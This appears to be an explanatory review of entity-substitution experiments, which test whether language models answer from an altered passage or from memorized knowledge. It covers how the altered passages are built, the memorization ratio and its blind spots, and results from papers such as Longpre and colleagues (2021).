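# Entity-substitution experiments: do language models follow an altered passage or their memorized answer?

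## What is an entity-substitution experiment, and how is one built?

An entity-substitution experiment tests whether a language model's answer comes from the text supplied with the question or from what the model learned in training. The experimenter takes a question and a passage that answers it, changes the answer in the passage, and asks the question again. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method for question answering. Its first example uses the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?" and a passage that opens with the United States declaring war on Germany on April 6, 1917. A model answers "Germany". The experimenters then replace "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout the passage, but the model still answers "Germany".

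The altered passage has to contradict what the model learned, so that reading and remembering lead to different answers. With the true passage, both lead to "Germany", and nobody can tell which one produced the answer. Longpre and colleagues call the information in the text supplied with the question *contextual knowledge*, and what a model has stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) *parametric knowledge*. Parametric knowledge is also called the model's memory, and a case in which the supplied text contradicts it is a *knowledge conflict*.

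In such a case, the model can give the *original answer* (Germany), the *substitute answer* (Taiwan), or an *other answer* that matches neither. If it gives the original answer despite the altered passage, that answer counts as memorized. Longpre and colleagues calculate a memorization ratio by dividing the number of original answers by the combined number of original and substitute answers.

Entity-substitution experiments matter in practice for systems that look up documents before they answer, partly to get facts newer than the model's training. If the model gives its memorized answer whatever the documents contain, new documents cannot correct it, and a user who checks the retrieved passage will find no support for the answer.

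### The models and the questions

Longpre and colleagues worked with systems of this kind, in which a *retriever* searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and a *reader* uses the question and those passages to produce an answer. Their main retriever was dense passage retrieval, which compares questions and passages as vectors. In some experiments they used TF-IDF, an older method that scores the words a question and a passage share. They used the retriever only in training, to supply one passage per question. At test time they gave the reader a passage known to contain the answer, or the altered copy of that passage, so a failed search at test time cannot explain the memorized answers in their results.

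Readers differ in what they can output. A *generative reader* writes its answer piece by piece and can produce any string, whether or not it appears in the passage. For this type, Longpre and colleagues used T5, a Google model, which they trained further on question answering. An *extractive reader* can only pick out a stretch of the passage. Theirs was built on RoBERTa. Once "Germany" has been removed from the passage, an extractive reader cannot give it as an answer, so the question of whether a model follows the passage or its memory applies mainly to generative readers.

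The questions came from two public datasets. The first, *Natural Questions* by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, collected queries of eight words or more that several people had typed into Google within a short time. An annotator saw each query next to a Wikipedia page from the top five search results and marked a *long answer*, usually a paragraph, that contained everything needed to answer the question, and inside it a *short answer*, typically one or more entities, if the page had one. Several of the query filters favoured questions beginning with "who", "when" or "where", which helps explain why the dataset suits experiments on names, dates and places.

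The second dataset, *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016), contains 119,633 questions on 12,744 CNN articles. Crowdworkers saw only an article's headline and summary points and wrote questions that the full article might answer. Other workers were given the full article and highlighted the answer or marked that there was none. Longpre and colleagues chose NewsQA partly because the answers to news questions tend to change over time, and a memorized answer does harm when it is out of date.

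They used versions of both datasets that Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, had prepared for a reading comprehension competition, where every answer had to be a span of text in the passage. From Natural Questions, Fisch and colleagues kept only the examples with a short answer and used the long answer as the passage, which left 104,071 training questions and 12,836 development questions (a development set is a portion held back from training). From NewsQA, they dropped questions without an answer or without agreement among annotators, which left 74,160 training questions and 4,212 development questions. Passages average 153 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Natural Questions and 599 in NewsQA.

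Longpre and colleagues trained a reader on one of two datasets and tested it on altered copies of questions from that dataset's training set, its development set, and the other dataset. They also split the development set of Natural Questions by *answer overlap*. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) defines a test question as having answer overlap if it shares at least one accepted answer with a training question. The split is useful because a reader that produced "Germany" as a correct answer in training has had an extra chance to memorize it.

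### From an example to its altered copy

Each example is a triple (*q*, *a*, *c*), where *q* is the question, *a* is the answer, and *c* is a passage containing *a*. The procedure maps it to (*q*, *a′*, *c′*), where *a′* is a new answer and *c′* is the same passage with every occurrence of *a* replaced by *a′*.

The first step is to identify which answers are named entities. Longpre and colleagues ran spaCy, an open-source text-processing library, on the answers. Its entity recognizer labels names and figures by type, and its entity linker finds the matching entry in Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things. They kept only answers of five types: person, date, number, organization and location.

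Next, the experimenter chooses *a′* by a rule they have set, called a substitution policy. The last step is to replace every mention of the original answer with *a′*. A poster by Longpre and colleagues shows a longer version of the war passage, in which a second sentence starts "Germany would go on"; in the altered copy it starts "Taiwan would go on". If the second "Germany" had remained, the passage would have supported two answers, and a model that gave the old one might have taken it from the passage instead of from memory.

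No person writes or checks anything in this procedure, so it is easy to run on tens of thousands of examples. However, it replaces strings without accounting for what the passage describes. In another example on the poster, the Chicago Bulls and the Seattle SuperSonics trade places in a sentence about who won the 1996 NBA finals. Plain replacement could not have produced that passage, because writing "Seattle SuperSonics" over every "Chicago Bulls" would have made the SuperSonics defeat themselves.

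### Four policies on one passage

The choice of *a′* determines what the experiment tests. Longpre and colleagues illustrate their four policies for choosing it with one question, "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", and one passage, about large gates in the clouds where Saint Peter stands guard.

*Corpus substitution* replaces the original answer *a* with another answer of the same type from the same dataset *D*, so *a′* comes from the set {*ā* ∈ *D* : type(*ā*) = type(*a*)}. Saint Peter is a person, so the pool includes Russell Wilson, Bon Jovi and the fashion designer Mary Quant, who replaces him in the example. Because both answers come from the same dataset, neither is unusual for questions of this sort. The substitution therefore mostly isolates the conflict between passage and memory, which is why this policy is the standard one.

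*Type-swap substitution* draws the replacement from the same dataset but requires it to be of a different type from the original answer, type(*ā*) ≠ type(*a*). The guard of the gates may become "September", the number 42, the town of St. Ives or, in the printed example, the United Nations. The passages are deliberately absurd, to isolate the effect of plausibility. A model might follow a passage that names the wrong person but fall back on memory when the passage puts an organization where a person belongs.

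*Popularity substitution* replaces the original answer *a* with a Wikidata entity of the same type whose popularity lies between two bounds, *p*ₗ and *p*ᵤ. The replacement *a′* is drawn from {*ā* ∈ *W* : type(*ā*) = type(*a*), *p*ₗ ≤ pop(*ā*) ≤ *p*ᵤ}, where *W* is Wikidata and pop(*ā*) is the monthly page views of the entity's Wikipedia article, which Longpre and colleagues estimated as of October 2019. For example, John Wayne can replace Saint Peter. They sorted people into five equal-sized groups by popularity and made five altered copies of every question whose answer was a person, taking one replacement from each group. The five copies are identical except for the replacement and its popularity.

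*Alias substitution* replaces the answer with another name for the same entity, taken from Wikidata's list of aliases, so it creates no conflict. For example, "Saint Peter" might become "Simon Peter" or "Petrus". Both the old name and the new one count as correct. This policy serves as a control for the other three. If a model answered "Saint Peter" from the unaltered passage but gives neither name after the substitution, the edit itself has disrupted the model, and editing may also cause part of the disruption under the other policies.

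To check the quality of the altered passages, Longpre and colleagues had people grade between 80 and 100 Natural Questions examples for each policy, along with a set of originals. For *fluency*, the grader judged whether the new answer fit grammatically into its sentence. For *correctness*, the grader read the question and the altered passage, then highlighted the words that answered the question. The correctness score is the share of cases in which the highlighted words matched the intended answer.

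| Passage | Guard of the gates | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Corpus substitution | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Type-swap substitution | the United Nations | 16% | not graded |
| Popularity substitution | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Alias substitution | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |

The 82% figure matters most for interpreting the later results. Human graders, who only had to find the answer, missed the substitute in nearly one in five corpus-substituted passages, so a model that always gave the substitute would do better than they did. Half of that shortfall existed before the substitution, since the graders also missed the intended answer in 9% of the original passages. The samples are also small, at 80 to 100 examples, which gives the 82% a margin of error of about eight points either way. The gap between the substituted and original passages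 could therefore be close to zero or nearly twice as large as measured. Longpre and colleagues conclude that the passages are good enough for average-case analysis but not as good as what human curators would write.

Some of the failures are easy to understand from the published examples. The type "number" covers more than counts, so a passage about American agriculture ended up with the phrase "1000 sq metres farmers". In a passage about the Jordan River, the answer "Jordan" became "His Airness", a nickname of the basketball player Michael Jordan. The entity linker had evidently matched the country to the wrong Jordan, and the replacement also changed the river's name to the "His Airness River". Popularity substitution does best in the table, perhaps because its experiment used only people, and one person's name nearly always fits grammatically in place of another's.

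### A language model chooses the replacement

The five entity types are coarse. "Organization" covers both a rock band and a ministry, for example, and Longpre and colleagues name finer types as a promising improvement. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) got finer types by using a language model to propose the substitute.

Li and colleagues generate fake answers by prompting T5 XXL, the largest T5 model they used. The prompt begins "Let's play a game of writing fake answers" and gives several example questions, each with a real answer and a fake one. For the question about World War I, the real answer is Germany and the fake one is Somalia. For the chief executive of Amazon, the real answer is Jeff Bezos and the fake one is Richard D. Fairbank, who also heads a large company. The prompt ends with a new question, its real answer and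 a gap for the fake one. When the question is in which country Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve the alliance, the real answer is Hungary and the model fills the gap with Russia. Li and colleagues then discard fake answers that are too long or that overlap heavily with the real answer, and replace every occurrence of the real answer in the passage with the fake one. This method replaces a country with another country and an executive with another executive, without anyone having defined those categories. In another of their examples, the question is which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to, and the altered passage replaces Pink Floyd with The Rolling Stones.

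Li and colleagues used these passages both to train and to test models, and the prompts behind the training data shared no entities with those behind the test data. Many passages in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with documents found by search, contain the answer string without answering the question. Replacing the answer in such a passage creates no real conflict, because the passage never supported the original answer. Li and colleagues therefore kept only original passages that shared words with the question and that a second model judged to support the answer.

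A plausible replacement answer may also be the one a model would give without the passage. Li and colleagues asked several models the TriviaQA training questions without any passage and counted how often the reply matched the fake answer. The rate was 6.6% for T5 XXL before any further training and 0.6% for PaLM 540B, a much larger Google model. In those cases, a response that matches the altered passage is not evidence that the model used it. This contamination is small, but it affects weaker models more.

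### An automatic filter at scale

Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, returned to drawing substitutes at random by type and focused on screening. Their dataset holds 99,094 altered examples from TriviaQA and from SQuAD, an older set of questions on Wikipedia paragraphs. They acknowledge that an AI agent carried out the research, from the first idea to the drafted manuscript, under human supervision and correction.

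To build a bank of possible replacements, Ju and colleagues ran spaCy over the 19,035 distinct SQuAD passages and collected 76,953 entities of eight types, including persons, organizations, dates, events, and national or religious groups. For each question, they then tried to match the answer to an entity in its passage, first by exact equality, then by one string containing the other, and finally by position, if the two shared at least half their characters. If there was a match, the program drew an entity of the same type from the bank. The new entity had to be between 0.3 and 3.0 times as long as the old one, so "Chicago" (seven letters) could be replaced by an entity of 3 to 21 characters. After five unsuitable draws, the program skipped the example.

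Each remaining example must pass six checks. The replacement must appear in the altered passage, which must differ from the original and have at least 50 characters. The original passage must not already contain the replacement, a check that would have excluded the passage in which the SuperSonics beat themselves. The old entity may occur at most ten times, and the new one must have at least two characters.

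The construction process discarded 43.3% of the 174,640 question-answer pairs. Of the discarded pairs, 64% had an answer that matched no named entity, 17.6% had no passage to alter, and for 16% the draws for a substitute answer ran out. The remaining checks removed few pairs.

Ju and colleagues report that a random audit of 200 examples found no faults. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the pipeline almost guarantees everything the audit checked: that the replacement was present, the original was gone, the passage had changed and its total length was reasonable. The sample also came only from the SQuAD half of the data. Ju and colleagues state that the checks do not cover fluency or sense, and their own examples show such faults. In one, David Soul, an actor born in Chicago, is instead from "Amritsar, Illinois", and the passage also mentions the Amritsar White Sox.

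In another example, the question asks which island group uses the rufiyaa. The recorded substitute answer is Sri Lanka, but the altered passage as printed still contains "the currency of the Maldives". This may be a misprint, but the matching rules also allow it, because when the recognizer finds a longer name that contains the answer, the program replaces the longer name and leaves the short one unchanged elsewhere. A model that correctly followed this passage would answer "Maldives" and be scored as relying on memory. Ju and colleagues tested no models on the dataset, so how often this happens is unknown.

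### Making sure there is a memory to contradict

Every procedure described so far creates an altered passage, but that alone doesn't establish that the model remembered the original answer. Longpre and colleagues had a partial guarantee, since they trained the reader models themselves and knew which questions and answers the training had covered. They also counted only examples that the reader had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, though it may have found those answers in the passage rather than remembered them.

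Li and colleagues had a stricter rule. They used *closed-book questions*, put to the model without any passage, and kept for the test only those that all five of their models had answered correctly before further training. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) applies a similar check to each model separately, because the answers recorded in a dataset may come from a different model. In ConflictQA, one of the collections it draws on, the "memory answer" attached to each question is what GPT-4 remembered when the collection was made. A newer model may remember something else, in which case the supposed conflict does not exist, and this becomes more likely as the dataset ages.

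The opposite worry is that the substitute answer might itself come from memory. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which tests a method for turning a passage into a small add-on to a model's weights, addresses this with two altered copies of the passage. In each copy, the experimenters replace the entity, number or date that answers the question with a different invented value of the same type. They then ask the same question about both copies. No training text can have supplied an invented name, so if each answer matches the name in its own copy, the passage must be the source. To test the passage directly against memory, they edit a separate set of passages to contradict facts that the model gets right unaided, such as the location of a famous landmark.

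*MemoReason* (2026) extends the idea from one answer to a whole document. It generates documents from templates with rules attached, replacing some or all of the entities with fictitious ones while keeping every rule satisfied. This avoids much of the nonsense that blind string replacement produces, and it lets the experimenters vary the share of entities replaced. In models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy on reasoning tasks fell as that share rose towards half, then partly recovered as it approached the whole. Unfamiliar names alone would not produce that recovery. *MemoReason* attributes the dip to conflict between the document and the model's memory, because a half-altered document makes new claims about entities that the model still knows.

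### What the method leaves out

Entity substitution works only when the answer is a name, a date or a number, which rules out many questions. Trischler and colleagues sorted the answers in NewsQA by linguistic form. Dates, numbers, persons, locations and other entities add up to about 41%, while common noun phrases such as "federal prosecutors" make up 22.2% and whole clauses such as "trampling on human rights" another 18.3%. In Natural Questions, only 35% of the training examples have a short answer. For another 13%, such as the question of why Queen Elizabeth signed her name "Elizabeth R", the annotators could mark a paragraph but nothing shorter. Some short answers are not entities either, such as "jet-black" for the color of John Wilkes Booth's hair, which an entity recognizer would not tag.

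So the experiments test only knowledge of facts whose answer is a name or short phrase that can be swapped for another. They cannot show whether a model would keep to its memory in the same way about why something happened or how to do something. There is some reason to expect a difference, because a passage explains a cause over several sentences, all of which an experimenter would have to rewrite. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* avoids this restriction by using multiple-choice questions, including some from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. A wrong option can then serve as the substitute, whatever its grammatical form. The drawback is that the model only has to return a letter instead of writing out the answer.

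The replacement also changes only the name. Ju and colleagues do not update pronouns or abbreviations, so a "he" that referred to Saint Peter remains after "the United Nations" replaces his name, as does any other detail that fits only the old answer. These leftovers can make the edited passage incoherent, which may be part of the reason a model prefers its memorized answer. The competition data that Longpre and colleagues used and the dataset of Ju and colleagues are also limited to English.

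## How is reliance on memory measured, and what can the measure hide?

Longpre and colleagues filter the questions before they calculate the memorization ratio, keeping only those that the model answers correctly from the unaltered passage. If *p*ₒ is the share of outputs on the altered passages that match the original answer and *p*ₛ the share that match the substitute answer, then

memorization ratio = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ).

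A score of 0% means the model never gave the original answer, and 100% means it never gave the substitute. An output counts as a match only if it matches the full accepted answer, so "the astros" does not match "the Houston Astros".

The filter removes questions the model got wrong even with the true passage, since a wrong answer from the altered passage means little in those cases. It also makes ratios harder to compare, because each model keeps its own set of questions. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) repeated the experiment with readers that can take in many passages at once. Its filter, together with the requirement that the answer be an entity, removed roughly 70 to 80% of the examples from Natural Questions and 60% of those from TriviaQA.

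### A falling ratio with no more readers of the passage

The ratio depends only on how *p*ₒ compares with *p*ₛ, so a model can give any number of other answers without changing its ratio. Some results from Chen and colleagues show this. Their main reader was Fusion-in-Decoder, a version of T5 that processes each passage separately and then writes one answer from all of them. The first row of the table repeats a result from Longpre and colleagues, and the column of other answers is 100% minus the original and substitute answers.

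| Passages in training / at test | Original | Substitute | Other | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 (Longpre and colleagues) | 17% | 47% | 36% | 27% |
| 1 / 1 | 10.1% | 61.1% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| 50 / 1 | 0.3% | 82.0% | 17.7% | 0.4% |
| 50 / 50 | 1.1% | 50.4% | 48.5% | 2.1% |

The ratio is 17 / (17 + 47), or about 27%, in the first row and 1.1 / (1.1 + 50.4), or about 2.1%, in the last. The second reader gives the substitute answer 50.4% of the time, against 47% for the first, a much smaller difference than someone who saw only the ratios would expect. Its share of original answers is 15.9 points lower, but 12.5 of those points went to answers that were neither the original nor the substitute.

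The first row comes from a different version of Natural Questions, so the second row makes a fairer starting point. Between it and the last row, the ratio falls from 14.1% to 2.1% while the share of substitute answers also *falls*, from 61.1% to 50.4%. The reader with 50 passages abandons its memory and still follows the altered text less often. One plausible reason is that 50 passages contain many other names to choose from. The same reader with a single passage at test time gives the substitute 82.0% of the time. Its ratio of 0.4% looks much like 2.1%, although the two results differ by more than 30 points in how often the model does what the passage requires. (Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in original answers itself to better training passages.)

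The ratio can also mislead in the other direction. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave Meta's Llama 2 7B one passage that agreed with its memory and one that contradicted it, then added irrelevant passages. With one irrelevant passage, the model gave its memorized answer 63.5% of the time and the contradicting answer 33.6% of the time. With three, it gave them 58.9% and 27.8% of the time, because it more often picked an answer from the irrelevant text. The ratio therefore rises from 65% to 68% even though the model gives its memorized answer less often.

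Reporting the shares next to the ratio solves this problem, because readers can then at least see how many answers matched neither the passage nor the model's memory. Some later papers do this. *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) defines one rate for answers that agree with the retrieved text and another for answers that agree with the model's own knowledge, and calculates the ratio from the two. *ParamMute* (2025), which tests a method for suppressing stored knowledge, also lists both rates beside the ratio for each model.

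### What the other answers are

Longpre and colleagues hand-sorted 40 other answers from each of three substitution policies and 40 from the extractive reader.

| Kind of other answer | Corpus | Type-swap | Alias | Corpus, extractive reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-match to the original answer | 7.5% | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Near-match to the substitute answer | 12.5% | 7.5% | – | 25% |
| Another answer the passage supports | 12.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | – |
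| Unrelated words from the passage | 17.5% | 22.5% | 27.5% | 65% |
| Invented answer | 47.5% | 65% | 15% | – |
| None of these | 2.5% | 0% | 15% | – |

Because scoring requires an exact match, near-matches to the original or substitute answer are counted as "other". For example, one question asks who won the American League, and the altered passage replaces the Houston Astros with "Hodgson". The model answers "the astros", which a person would score as memory. In another passage, "New Amsterdam" defeats the Bay of Pigs invasion, and the model answers "Amsterdam", which a person would score as reading. Under corpus substitution, such near-matches make up a fifth of the other answers, but correcting them would hardly change the ratio. If the same proportions held for the 36% of answers counted as other in the first row of the earlier table, 2.7 percentage points would move to the original answer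 and 4.5 to the substitute, raising the ratio from 27% to 28%.

Near-matches matter more under alias substitution, a control that replaces the original name with another name for the same entity. At least 15% of outputs there were scored as "other" answers, although nothing in the passage contradicted the model's memory. In a sample of these answers, 40% were near-matches to the original answer, so part of the apparent disruption comes from the scoring.

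Near-matches to the original answer have to be interpreted differently for the extractive reader, because it can only output words from the passage. When it outputs something close to the original answer, a shortened form of the name must have survived the substitution. In those cases the altered passage is flawed, and memory need not have played any part.

Sometimes the passage supports a second answer. When asked where Abby went to college, the model did not give the substitute "Canberra" but answered Georgia State University, where the passage says she earned her master's degree. The model read the passage correctly, but the scoring counted its answer as neither reading nor memory. The unrelated spans are mistakes. When asked how many farmers there are in the United States, the model gave 757,900, the passage's figure for agricultural workers.

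The largest group under corpus substitution is invented answers, which appear neither in the passage nor in the dataset's record. When asked what "El Pollo Loco" means, for example, the model wrote "the oiled bird", where the original answer was "The Crazy Chicken" and the substitute was "Chile". The model's answer matches neither, but it is much closer in meaning to the original, so stored knowledge may have shaped it. If many invented answers arise this way, the ratio underestimates the influence of memory. A sample of 40 cases is too small to settle whether they do, and it also leaves the 47.5% uncertain by about 15 points either way.

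Longpre and colleagues say implausible substitutes are one reason a model invents an answer or picks a random span. The type-swap column supports this, since 65% of the other answers were inventions when the passage put an entity of the wrong type in the answer's place. The model apparently detected that the substitute did not fit but failed to recover the right answer.

The models' confidence supports the same conclusion. For questions from the training set, Longpre and colleagues compared the probability the model gave its answer before and after the substitution. Confidence was higher on the unaltered passage in 87.1% of cases where the model then gave an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute, compared with 69.9% where it gave the substitute and 63.3% where it gave the original. A system could therefore decline to answer when its confidence is low, although, as Longpre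 and colleagues point out, this only replaces a wrong answer with no answer. Chen and colleagues found a weaker effect. When they altered the answer in all 100 of a reader's passages, its confidence fell in only 52% of the Natural Questions examples.

### A model cannot fall back on what it never knew

Even a complete table of original, substitute and other answers doesn't separate how much a model remembers from how often it follows its memory instead of the passage. If a model remembers the answers to a share *k* of the questions that survive the filter, and gives the remembered answer in a share *r* of those, then the share of original answers is *p*ₒ = *k* × *r*. Suppose two models each give the remembered answer half the time when they have one, but one remembers 80% of the answers and the other 20%. If both give the substitute in every remaining case, their memorization ratios are 40%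 and 10%. The second model seems much more faithful to the passage only because it remembers fewer answers.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) put a single false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, before a question about the same fact. When the question was who wrote a book, the smaller of their 31 models almost never gave the memorized answer. But several of those models could not name a single author even without the false statement.

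The filter on the unaltered passage does not remove this confound. A reader can find "Germany" in a passage about the First World War without having stored the fact, and the question then passes the filter. If the experimenters replace "Germany" with "Taiwan" and the reader answers "Taiwan", they count this as the passage overriding memory, even though the reader had no stored answer. The problem is smaller for questions that the reader practised on in training. For questions and answers new to the reader, a low ratio could mean either that it reads well or that it never knew the original answer.

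### Asking without the passage

The usual remedy is to ask the question closed-book, meaning without a passage. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) describes this as the standard way to find out which facts a model knows, but says that no single approach is correct. An experimenter can then restrict the test to questions the model answers unaided, as Li and colleagues did with their five models.

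Counting only correct closed-book answers as memory leaves out the false things models remember. Xie and colleagues therefore counted whatever the model answered closed-book as its memory. When asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, one model answered Martin Ransohoff. The producer was Otto Preminger, so the passage that contradicted the model's memory was accurate. False memories like this are common on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata facts, where GPT-4 answered 50.8% of the questions correctly, 48.7% incorrectly, and 0.5% with "Unknown". Keeping only the correct answers would have excluded almost half of its answers.

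This choice means that a wrong answer may be a guess. Xie and colleagues discarded the "Unknown" replies, but models differ greatly in how often they give that reply. ChatGPT gave it on 11.0% of the PopQA questions, whereas Llama 2 7B never did, although only 24.1% of its answers were right.

To remove guesses, Xie and colleagues also asked each model to write out the background to its answer. A second model checked that this text supported the answer. They then gave the text back to the first model as evidence and repeated the question. A model with a settled memory should give the same answer again. On PopQA, GPT-4 changed its answer in 3.9% of cases and Vicuna 33B, an open model, in 16.6%, and the researchers dropped those questions. Their ratio has the same form as the one from Longpre and colleagues, but its numerator counts the model's own remembered answers, including false ones, and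 its questions cover only memories that passed these checks. The two ratios therefore measure different things and should not be compared directly.

Chen and colleagues trained a closed-book T5 on the same questions without passages and compared its answers with those of the reader that had unaltered passages. On Natural Questions, the answers differed in 70.9% of cases. This suggests that the passages had a large effect, but the estimate is rough because the separately trained T5 is only a stand-in for the reader's memory, and the two models may differ for other reasons.

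The result of a closed-book check also depends on the prompt's wording. Fouilhé and colleagues tested recall with an unfinished sentence ("The capital of X is"), but tested the conflict between memory and the contradicting text with an explicit question and a space for the answer. A model might complete the sentence correctly but fail to retrieve the same fact when given the question. The safest check uses the same wording with and without the contradicting text.

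### Limiting the possible answers

A long free-text reply can contain both the memorized answer and the substitute, perhaps with a remark that the sources disagree, and a string search cannot tell which one the model presents as correct. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by having the model choose between the memorized answer, the contradicting answer and "Uncertain". Every reply then falls into a definite category, and the model can signal a conflict by choosing "Uncertain".

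The format also changes the task. The passage removes the memorized answer, but the options show it again, so the model only has to recognize it. The format also leaves no room for invented answers. How often a model chooses "Uncertain" depends on its willingness to pick that option as well as its actual uncertainty. When Xie and colleagues supplied only an irrelevant passage and added an option drawn from it, ChatGPT chose "Uncertain" 72.0% of the time. Llama 2 7B chose it 1.4% of the time and chose the irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time. The ratio excludes "Uncertain" replies, so their share has to be reported separately, as does the share of other answers.

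Fouilhé and colleagues took a second route and compared the probabilities that a model assigns to the two candidate answers. For a prompt *x*, they record

*ŷ* = argmax log *P*(*y* | *x*), with *y* either the memorized or the substitute answer.

This method takes whichever of the two candidate answers the model rates as more likely to come next. It needs no generated text, so a reply that begins with a preamble or breaks off early cannot affect the result. It also detects weak preferences that don't appear in the output. Even models that could not name a book's author rated the true author above a random alternative at least half the time. Fouilhé and colleagues interpret this as a trace of stored knowledge, but the lowest of these scores is no better than chance.

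Fouilhé and colleagues also checked the probability comparison against the answers the models actually wrote. The two methods had a correlation of about 0.98 for how often a model prefers its memory, but only about 0.73 for how often it prefers the context, mainly because models sometimes write a third answer, which the comparison cannot record. A model that would have written "Paris" for the capital of Poland still counts as favouring either Warsaw or London. The comparison therefore hides other answers even more thoroughly than the ratio does, because it assigns them to one of the two categories instead of leaving them out. It also requires access to the probabilities, which restricted the study to models with published weights.

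### Measuring how far the answer moves

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, object that the ratio usually summarizes a model in a single number, although some facts and passages may be much more influential than others. They also object that it applies only when the passage contradicts the model's memorized answer, so it cannot describe a passage that agrees with that answer. They replace the ratio with two scores based on the model's whole distribution over possible answers.

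The *persuasion score* belongs to a passage *c* and a question *q* about a particular entity:

ψ(*c*, *q*) = Σₐ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) · log [ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) / *p*(*a* | *q*) ].

Here *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) is the probability of answer *a* when the model sees this passage, and *p*(*a* | *q*) is the probability averaged over all the passages in the experiment. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much one differs from another. It is zero if the passage makes no difference. The *susceptibility score* belongs to the question alone and averages the persuasion scores of all passages, each weighted by its probability *p*(*c*):

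χ(*q*) = Σ_c *p*(*c*) · ψ(*c*, *q*).

This average equals the mutual information between passage and answer, which is how much knowing the passage reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. It ranges from zero, when the passage has no influence on the answer, to the full uncertainty about the answer, when the passage determines it.

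A small example shows how the susceptibility score differs from the ratio. Two equally common passages give the capital of Poland as London and Oslo, respectively. A model that always follows the passage has a ratio of 0% and a susceptibility of log 2, about 0.69 nats. A model that always answers "Warsaw" has a ratio of 100% and a susceptibility of zero. A model that answers "Madrid" after the first passage and "Rome" after the second also has a susceptibility of 0.69 nats, but its ratio is undefined because *p*ₒ and *p*ₛ are both zero. The susceptibility score therefore includes the other answers that the ratio discards, but it measures whether passages influence the model, not whether the model follows them.

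Du and colleagues compared the two measures on Pythia 6.9B, an open model, calculating a separate ratio for each entity. As expected, entities with a high ratio tended to have low susceptibility, but those with a low ratio ranged from low to high susceptibility. Some of the low-ratio entities were probably ones whose facts the model did not know, which the ratio does not distinguish from facts it knew but abandoned for the passage's version. To test the role of knowledge directly, Du and colleagues included invented entities such as "Udo König", about which the model can have no memory. Real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations on open questions and 61 on yes-or-no questions. The susceptibility score therefore reflects a lack of knowledge, though not on every topic.

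Its validation is also uneven. If the persuasion score works as intended, statements that persuaded the model should score higher than those that did not. They did so by a statistically significant margin for 59% of the relations with open questions, but only 34% with yes-or-no questions. For yes-or-no questions, susceptibility even tended to rise with the ratio. Du and colleagues suggest that the added statements may have made the model more confident in "Yes", which was always the original answer. Such a shift counts as susceptibility even though it moves the model closer to its memorized answer.

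The scores depend heavily on which passages are averaged. Du and colleagues used 600 equally weighted one-sentence statements for each relation, only six of which mentioned any given entity. The other 99% were about something else, so a high susceptibility score may partly reflect distraction by irrelevant text. They also approximated the answer by its first token to save computation, so the score cannot show a change from the memorized answer to the substitute if both begin with the same token.

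## How often do models give the memorized answer?

In their main experiment, Longpre and colleagues trained T5 readers on one retrieved passage per question. They then tested the readers on corpus substitutions, which replace the original answer with another of the same type from the same dataset, and counted only questions that the reader had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. The reader trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, depending on the set of test questions, and rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. The reader trained on NewsQA gave the original answer up to 75% of the time and the substitute far less often than the first reader.

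The two readers make different kinds of errors. On questions from its own training set, the Natural Questions reader has a memorization ratio of 29.5%. If it gives the original answer to 20% of those questions, it gives the substitute to about 48% and something else to the remaining 32%, so other answers are more common than memorized ones. The NewsQA reader mostly gives memorized answers. Where these make up 75% of its outputs, its ratio must be at least 75%, however the remaining outputs are split between substitutes and other answers.

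Longpre and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible cause is that the NewsQA crowdworkers wrote each question about one particular article, which may have left many questions too vague for a search across many documents. During training, the retriever would then often supply a passage without the answer, and the reader could learn the right output only by memorizing it.

### Why familiar questions produce more memorized answers

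The reader trained on Natural Questions had sharply different results on the four sets of questions used to test it. The second column gives its accuracy on unaltered passages, and the last column gives the share of cases in which its confidence fell after the substitution.

| Test questions | Correct, unaltered passage | Memorization ratio | Less confident after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 70.9% | 29.5% | 74.2% |
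| Development set, answer overlap | 62.7% | 27.1% | 74.4% |
| Development set, no answer overlap | 32.9% | 1.5% | 64.1% |
| NewsQA | 21.4% | 9.3% | 68.5% |

The most informative comparison is between two halves of the development set, split by whether the correct answer had also been an answer in training. Both halves contain Google queries with Wikipedia passages, and the reader was trained on neither. The ratio is 27.1% for questions with answer overlap and 1.5% for those without, so the memory that competes with the passage in this experiment comes mostly from the training on question answering. T5 could also have recalled answers from the large amount of general text it had read before that training, but on questions without answer overlap it almost never gave a recalled answer instead of the one in the passage.

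It is less obvious why the ratio for answer overlap is nearly as high as for the training questions themselves. Many development questions closely resemble training questions, so when an answer overlaps, the reader has often been trained on much the same question in different words. The reader may also be more likely to output names that it has often produced before, whatever the question. Splitting the questions by answer overlap cannot separate these two explanations.

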